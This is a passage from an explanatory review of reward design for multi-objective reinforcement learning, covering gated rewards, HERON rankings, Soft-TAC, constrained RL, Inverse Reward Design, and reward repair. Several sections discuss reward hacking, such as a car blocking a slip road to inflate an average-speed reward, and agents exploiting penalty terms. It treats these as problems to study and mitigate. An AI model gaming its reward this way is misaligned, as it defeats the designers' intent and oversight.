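Liu and colleagues tested the same idea in a more controlled way by retraining the 7B maths model with a length reward that it received only for correct answers.

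| AIME results | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, length always rewarded | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, length rewarded only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length always rewarded | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, length rewarded only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With GDPO, accuracy rose above the 55.4% the model had before training. The weight on length also began to work as intended, since lowering it from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong answers. But the benefit depended on the training method. With GRPO, accuracy fell on three of the other four sets of problems and stayed the same on the fourth.

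Gating also has drawbacks. In the two bottom rows of Verma's gated reward, a wrong answer after careful research gets the same reward as a wild guess, and wasted searches and broken tool calls carry no penalty when the answer is wrong. If searches cost the overseer money, they cost the same whether the answer is right or wrong. Similarly, overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3% because gating removes the incentive to keep wrong answers short.

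Large penalties can make the gate favour wrong answers over correct ones. If the behaviour terms add up to less than −1.37, a fully correct answer earns a negative reward, while a completely wrong one earns zero. The designer therefore still has to limit the penalties. If a task is so hard that nearly every answer has an F1 of zero, the gate sets almost every reward to zero and the model has nothing to learn from. Verma recommends first training on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

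### How far one project's experience goes

Verma's results leave it unclear how much of the collapse the ungated sum caused. In a later comparison, a run without the gate declined but did not collapse. A run rewarded only for F1 did collapse, even though it had no behaviour terms to exploit. Three tests were each meant to remove a single behaviour term, but two stopped early, one of them because it ran out of memory, and the third had not started.

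The drop in accuracy may also be less certain than it looks. Early in the project, Verma compared versions of the model on about 36 questions from each data set. If the averages of 26.8% and 19.9% came from six data sets of that size, each would have a margin of error of about six points. The best version averaged 30.8% and 23.1% in two later evaluations with 500 questions per data set, and Verma has not resolved the difference. Verma also counts GDPO among the ideas that failed in this project, although it worked for Liu and colleagues and for Qian and colleagues.

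## What can overseers specify instead of weights?

With adaptive weights and gates, the designer still has to choose many numbers. An overseer can instead supply information that may be easier to give, and let a program turn it into a reward. Researchers have tried this with rankings of the factors, comparisons between episodes, limits on behaviour, and a separate reward for each environment.

### A ranking of the factors

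HERON, the method of Bukharin and colleagues, asks the overseer to list the factors in order of importance. It then has four steps:

1. Record stretches of behaviour from an initial policy, which may be random.
2. Compare the stretches in pairs on the top factor. If they differ by more than a set margin, the better one wins. If not, compare them on the next factor, and discard the pair if no factor separates them.
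3. Train a reward model, a neural network that scores each step, so that winners get higher totals than losers.
4. Train a policy on this reward. If the initial policy was poor, repeat the process with recordings of the new one.

The third step relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ depends on the difference between their total scores:

P(τ₁ preferred to τ₂) = σ(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

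Training minimises the average of −log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)). This loss is 0.69 when the two totals are equal and 0.13 when the winner's total is 2 higher.

The overseer gives no weights, but the margins still determine how the factors trade off. For example, a traffic controller might rank queue length first and waiting time second, with margins of 10 cars and 8 minutes.

| Recording | Queue | Waiting (minutes) |
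|---|---|---|
| A | 126 | 30 |
| B | 120 | 45 |
| C | 114 | 60 |

The queues in A and B differ by only 6 cars, so the comparison depends on waiting time, and A wins. B beats C for the same reason. But C's queue is 12 cars shorter than A's, so C beats A regardless of waiting time. No reward model can reproduce all three results, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A.

The margins also determine how often each factor gets to decide. The table shows this for six independent factors with bell-shaped distributions.

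| Margin, in standard deviations | First factor decides | Second | Third to sixth | Pair discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 48% | 25% | 25% | 2% |
| 2 | 16% | 13% | 35% | 36% |

Bukharin and colleagues set each margin to one standard deviation of the factor in the recorded data, and report that anything from 0 to 2 works well. This suggests that the margin needs little tuning, but with a margin of 0 the top factor decides nearly every pair. If that works well on a task, the lower factors can't matter much there. In their traffic experiment, with a margin of one standard deviation, each level decided a roughly similar number of pairs, unlike in the table. The same ranking can therefore give a factor more or less influence depending on how the data are distributed.

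### How well HERON works

In the 2025 conference version of their paper, Bukharin and colleagues tested HERON on traffic lights, programming, language-model answers and robots. On the traffic task, a two-by-two grid of junctions, HERON scored higher than every alternative (p < 0.005), including the agent trained directly on the six-factor formula that defined the score. That formula is itself a weighted sum, so the result shows only that HERON's reward was easier to learn from and cannot demonstrate approximation bias.

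The ranking influenced the controller's behaviour. When the number of cars passed was ranked first, moving queue length, waiting time or delay into second place greatly improved whichever factor was moved. Rankings that put waiting time near the bottom gave unstable results on the formula, because the controller could leave a few cars waiting for a long time.

In another test, the speed limit changed from 35 mph to 25, 30, 40 or 45 mph halfway through training. HERON still reached a high score. A weighted-sum agent with the usual learning rate performed badly, and one with a much smaller learning rate was stable but learned slowly and ended with a worse policy. HERON has an advantage here because its comparisons stay the same if a factor and its margin both double. A weighted sum would have the same property if the designer renormalised its factors whenever conditions changed. This property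 is not always desirable, because a margin that grows with energy use would hide the real cost of the extra electricity the robot uses in the hills.

For programming, HERON ranked the share of tests passed as first, the type of error second and similarity to an expert's program third. One baseline was CodeRL, an earlier system that gives −1 for code that fails to compile, −0.6 for a runtime error, −0.3 for a failed test and 1 for passing every test. The other baseline added λ times the similarity score to CodeRL's reward. The table shows the percentage of problems solved in two collections, APPS and MBPP.

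| | CodeRL | CodeRL plus similarity | HERON |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, one attempt | 1.71 | 1.23 | 1.72 |
| APPS, 50 attempts | 9.81 | 7.62 | 10.19 |
| MBPP, one attempt | 6.58 | 6.58 | 7.40 |

This test is the fairest because none of the rewards defines its metric, solving problems. But HERON's lead over CodeRL on APPS is small, and CodeRL's reward assigns a value to each of four outcomes rather than adding up several weighted factors. The middle column is also hard to explain by the form of the reward. The researchers tried values of λ down to 0.001, where similarity can hardly change the total, so the best λ should have done about as well as CodeRL. It did worse, which suggests that training varied a good deal between runs.

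HERON also needed an extra number, α, for this task. The researchers multiplied its learned reward by α³ for a program that passed every test, α² for one that failed a test and α for one with an error, and tried α = 1, 2 and 3. With α = 3 the multipliers are 27, 9 and 3, so the designer is again choosing how much one outcome counts relative to another.

In the robot tasks, as before, the true reward was a weighted sum and the baseline used tuned weights of β, β², β³ and so on.

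| Reward used in training | Ant | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Tuned shrinking weights | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| HERON | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 1.00 |

The Half-Cheetah reward has only two factors, progress and power use. Knowing which matters more was not enough to match the right weights, as HERON reached only about two-thirds of the score they gave. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledged in their 2024 preprint that HERON cannot always match the true reward, but the 2025 text omits this.

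For language-model answers, HERON won 64.6% of comparisons against the starting model, and the better of two weighted sums won 57.1%. HERON used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model, while the weighted sums used a different algorithm, so the gain could come from the algorithm or from replacing the weighted sum.

The tuning results support HERON more clearly. On the traffic task, an automated search over unrestricted weights could also train good policies, but it needed 5 to 15 times as many tuning rounds. Each HERON run took about 25% longer, a small increase by comparison. HERON has this advantage only if the overseer knows the ranking or most of it, since the number of possible rankings to try grows from 6 for three factors in unknown order to 720 for six.

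### Comparisons between episodes

If the overseer cannot rank the factors, they may still be able to watch two episodes and say which is better. Muslimani and colleagues use such comparisons to learn the weights, with a loss based on the alignment coefficient from their Lunar Lander study. The coefficient itself is no use for this, because it stays constant until a change in the weights reverses a pair and then jumps. Their version, Soft-TAC, replaces the jumps with a smooth curve:

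loss = 1 − average of y·tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two episodes, and y is 1 if the expert prefers the first and −1 if they prefer the second. A larger α makes the curve steeper and closer to the original coefficient.

The usual alternative is the Bradley–Terry loss, also called cross-entropy, which treats mistakes very differently. The table shows how strongly one pair pushes the returns apart under each loss, depending on how far the preferred episode is ahead, with α = 1.

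| Lead of the preferred episode | Push under cross-entropy | Push under Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| −3 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| −10 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

With cross-entropy, the pairs that the reward gets most wrong have the most influence on training, while Soft-TAC gives them almost no influence. This helps if the expert clicked the wrong button or judged something that the factors don't measure. But if the reward starts out badly wrong, the pairs that could correct it have little effect.

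In Lunar Lander, the weights learned with Soft-TAC achieved the 70% landing rate mentioned earlier. Those learned with cross-entropy achieved 50%, but with ten runs each, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.29).

The differences were larger in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. For fast driving, the researchers made 1,429 comparisons among 56 recorded drives by the game's own drivers, always preferring the drive with the shorter lap time. They learned only the weight on progress along the track and left the other weights unchanged.

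| | Default | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on progress | 1.0 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| Average lap time (seconds) | 276.0 | 277.7 | 270.7 |
| Incomplete laps, out of 552 cars | 5.0 | 11.0 | 1.2 |

Soft-TAC did best on both measures, but the top row shows that two standard losses trained on the same comparisons produced weights that differ by a factor of 14. A comparison shows only which lap was better, so how far the weight is raised depends partly on the loss function, which the overseer did not choose.

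The researchers also used 118 comparisons to teach aggressive and timid driving, this time learning the weights on overtaking and collisions. For the aggressive style, Soft-TAC raised the overtaking weight from 0.5 to 2.7 and cut the collision penalty to almost zero. The agent had more collisions and left the track more often than one trained on the default reward, but did not finish significantly higher. For the timid style, Soft-TAC removed the overtaking reward and raised the collision penalty from 0.5 to 2.4. The agent drove more cautiously and finished further back.

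The learned reward is still a weighted sum in both Lunar Lander and Gran Turismo. Muslimani and colleagues explicitly assume in the user study that the given factors are sufficient. Comparisons can replace hand tuning in this setting but cannot remove approximation bias.

A neural network that learns from raw observations avoids that restriction but needs far more data. The researchers gave such networks an average of 5,700 comparisons per person for the Hopper robot task and 9,900 for Reacher. On Hopper, agents trained with Soft-TAC scored 1,011 on the standard reward, while agents trained directly on that reward scored 2,540. Some of the gap may exist because the people who judged the clips had different priorities from those built into the standard reward.

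### Limits on behaviour

Some requirements are easier to state as limits, such as "stay out of lava 99% of the time". *Constrained reinforcement learning* maximises the main reward subject to such limits:

maximise J(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ dₖ for every k

where Cₖ is how often the agent breaks requirement k and dₖ is the highest rate the overseer accepts. Roy and colleagues recommend measuring each requirement as a yes-or-no event, so that the threshold is a plain percentage. With other measures of cost, designers may first have to train an unconstrained agent to learn what range of values is normal.

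The algorithm gives each limit a multiplier λₖ and trains the agent on

r = R − λ₁c₁ − … − λₖcₖ

where cₖ is 1 when the agent breaks requirement k and 0 otherwise. After each round it updates the multiplier:

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η(Cₖ − dₖ))

Suppose the step size η is 10 and the agent may spend 1% of its time in lava. The penalty rises by 0.5 if the agent spends 6% of its time there, and falls by 0.05 if it spends 0.5%. The agent always trains on a weighted sum, but the program finds the weights using the threshold the overseer chose.

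Unlike a weight, a threshold has the same meaning in every environment. When the lava is harder to avoid, the algorithm can find a new penalty that meets the threshold, whereas a designer who set the weight by hand would have to tune it again. A threshold also lets the agent go back to optimizing the main task once it has met the requirement.

The threshold is still a crude judgement about trade-offs. Under a 1% limit, the agent gains nothing by reducing its time in lava from 0.9% to zero, and 1.1% is unacceptable however much it would help with the task. The limit also applies to the average, so an agent that spends one whole episode in every hundred in lava complies with it.

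Limits have the same problem as weighted sums when training enforces them through an adjustable weight, called a multiplier. Suppose the delivery robot, whose three policies score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on speed and safety, must score at least 4 on safety. With a multiplier of λ on safety, the policies' totals are 10, 10λ and 4 + 4λ. The fast policy has the highest total when λ is below 1 and the safe one when λ is above 1, so the balanced policy never has the highest total. Training raises λ while the robot is unsafe and lowers it once the robot is safer than necessary, so the robot can swing back and forth between the extremes. A robot that may randomise could choose the safe policy 40% of the time and the fast one otherwise, averaging (6, 4), but a designer who keeps only the last policy may get either extreme.

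### When limits conflict

Roy and colleagues tested what happens when the agent cannot meet a limit. They told it never to touch the ground, which was impossible, and after 7.5 million steps replaced this with a limit it could meet. The multiplier grew throughout the first phase until the updates became so large that learning collapsed. Their remedy is to make the multipliers share a fixed total:

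λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + exp(z₁) + … + exp(z_K))

The algorithm adjusts the z values, a₀ is a constant, and the main reward gets what is left of the total of 1. This kept training stable. If a limit is impossible to meet, the overseer still has to decide which requirement to relax.

Limits can also be compatible but hard to meet together while still reaching the goal. In the video-game arena of the earlier grid searches, agents learned to respect each of five limits when it was imposed alone. With all five at once, they respected the limits but failed completely to reach the goal. They had settled into a trivial behaviour that broke no limits, and almost any step towards the goal would have broken one.

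The shared total makes this worse. If a₀ is 0 and all five z values have risen to 2, the main reward keeps less than 3% of the total. Roy and colleagues therefore add success as a sixth limit, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. They also let the main reward use this limit's multiplier whenever that multiplier is larger than its own. If the sixth z is also 2, this raises the weight on the main reward from about 2% to 16%. With this change, the agents satisfied every limit and reached the goal. The method also worked in a larger game world with four limits, though it took up to 50 million steps.

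### Written rewards as evidence

A designer who prefers to keep setting weights can have the agent interpret them less literally. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the designer chose a reward because it led to good behaviour in the training environment. Other rewards would have led to the same behaviour there, and any of them might be what the designer wanted.

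Let w̃ be the written weights and z̃ the average factor totals of the behaviour they produce in training. The probability that w are the true weights is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·z̃) / N(w)

P(w) is how plausible w seemed beforehand, and a larger β means more trust in the designer. N(w) is the sum of the same exponential over every reward the designer could have written. Computing N(w) exactly would require finding the best behaviour under each of those rewards, so the researchers approximate it. One of their approximations treats the written reward as β demonstrations of good behaviour. The method also requires the set of rewards the designer could choose from, as *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) makes explicit.

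The main example is a robot that trains on grass and dirt and later encounters lava. Lava's total in z̃ is zero because there was none in training, so the written reward provides no evidence about the true weight on lava. Suppose that weight is equally likely to be −10, 0 or 10, and each move subtracts 1 point from the reward. The robot can take a shortcut of 6 moves, 2 of them on lava, or a detour of 10 moves.

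| True weight on lava | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −26 | −10 |
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 10 | 14 | −10 |
| Average | −6 | −10 |
| Worst case | −26 | −10 |

A robot that is uncertain about the reward still drives through the lava if it maximises the average, and takes the detour only if it plans for the worst case. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several ways to plan cautiously, including maximising the worst case for each state or for a whole route, and comparing each state with a familiar baseline.

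The robot's choice depends on the range of weights considered plausible, which someone has to set. If the worst plausible weight were −1 instead of −10, the shortcut's worst case would be −8, and the robot would take it. A wide range makes the robot avoid harmless new things, such as fresh paint, as well as lava.

In simulation, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that robots using this method with cautious planning did much better than robots that took the written reward literally. In some versions, the designer had not defined a factor for lava, so the robot had to detect that its raw sensor readings were unfamiliar. The method also helped when two sensors that always agreed in training began to disagree. The literal robot went to squares that only one sensor identified as the target, while the cautious robot chose a target on which both agreed. These experiments all used small grid worlds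 with linear rewards.

### A separate reward for each environment

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) uses the same idea to make rewards easier to write. A designer who needs one reward for five environments often fixes the behaviour in one and breaks it in another. The method lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment, then looks for weights that explain all five by multiplying together the probability of each written reward given those weights.

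Suppose a robot arm must keep away from people's heads and from a vase. It behaves well in the first room if the ratio of the head weight to the vase weight is at least 1.5, and in the second room if the ratio is at most 2.5. The designer chooses a ratio of 5 for the first room and 1 for the second. Averaging these gives 3, which fails in the second room. The method instead compares the behaviour the rewards produce, so any ratio between 1.5 and 2.5 accounts for both choices, because it produces good behaviour in both rooms.

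Ratner and colleagues compared writing a separate reward for each environment with writing a single reward for all of them. They tested 30 people on a grid world and 60 on a simulated robot arm with four weights. Participants moved sliders until the robot followed a path they had been shown. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments, and participants found it much easier. Part of the benefit could have come from treating the separate rewards as evidence about the intended reward, so the researchers also treated the single reward as evidence. That improved its results, but separate rewards still did better.

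Further grid-world studies showed when dividing the work helps:

- It worked best when each environment contained three or four of the five terrain types. With two or all five, the approaches did about equally well.
- It saved a significant amount of time with five environments, but not with three, seven or nine. Regret was lower throughout.
- Environments in which few weights worked took longer to solve, but they narrowed down the true weights more and led to lower regret elsewhere.

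Showing participants the right path removed a large part of a real overseer's job, which is deciding what good behaviour looks like. The designer also makes fewer adjustments, but the program has to find the best behaviour for many candidate rewards in every environment. That is practical for planning a robot arm's path, but infeasible if each candidate needs ten days of training.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) keeps the designer's written reward and adds a correction, g, learned from human comparisons. In each round, an agent is trained on the current reward, a person compares its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and g is updated. A neural network computes g from each step, so the repaired reward need not be a weighted sum.

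When the written reward ranks a pair of episodes wrongly, the correction could raise the score of the better episode or lower the score of the worse one. The method favours lowering the worse one's score, on the theory that most reward hacking comes from rewards that score some behaviour too highly. For example, a reward for average traffic speed gives too high a score to a car that blocks a slip road. The method also penalises corrections to pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly. Two more weights control these preferences, and they shrink over time in case the theory is wrong.

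On the reward-hacking tasks of Pan and colleagues, this method matched or beat all the alternatives and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. The reference policy did not have to be good, unlike the base policy in Laidlaw and colleagues' method. But a program generated the preferences from the true reward, so the experiments don't show how well the method works when people disagree or misjudge what they see.

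### Which of the three charges each method answers

The table compares the methods on the three charges that Bukharin and colleagues made in 2023 against hand-built rewards.

| What the overseer gives | Approximation bias | Tuning cost | Lack of granularity | Numbers still to choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking (HERON) | Partly answered | Lower if the ranking is known | Partly answered | A margin for each factor; α for code |
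| Comparisons, learned weights (Soft-TAC) | Not answered | Lower | Not answered | α and training settings |
| Comparisons, neural network | Answered in principle | Moves to collecting comparisons | Answered in principle | Network and training settings |
| Limits | Partly answered | Lower | Not answered | A threshold for each limit; η and a₀ |
| Separate rewards | Not answered with linear rewards | Lower for the designer | Not answered | Weights for each environment; β and the prior |

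HERON's reward model can be nonlinear, unlike a weighted sum, but it learns from a tree that uses only the listed factors and treats any two values within a margin as equal. Limits can express "maximise speed once safety is adequate", which no fixed weights can do in every environment. But within one environment, the best policy that respects the limits also maximises some weighted sum, provided the agent may randomise. So limits help the overseer choose a policy more than they add to the policies that weights can reach.

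Only a network that reads raw observations can pick up something the overseer cares about but never listed. This option also takes the most human effort, because people have to judge hundreds or thousands of whole episodes. Bukharin and colleagues built HERON for overseers who cannot collect that many judgements. An overseer who already has a short list of good factors has little reason to collect them.
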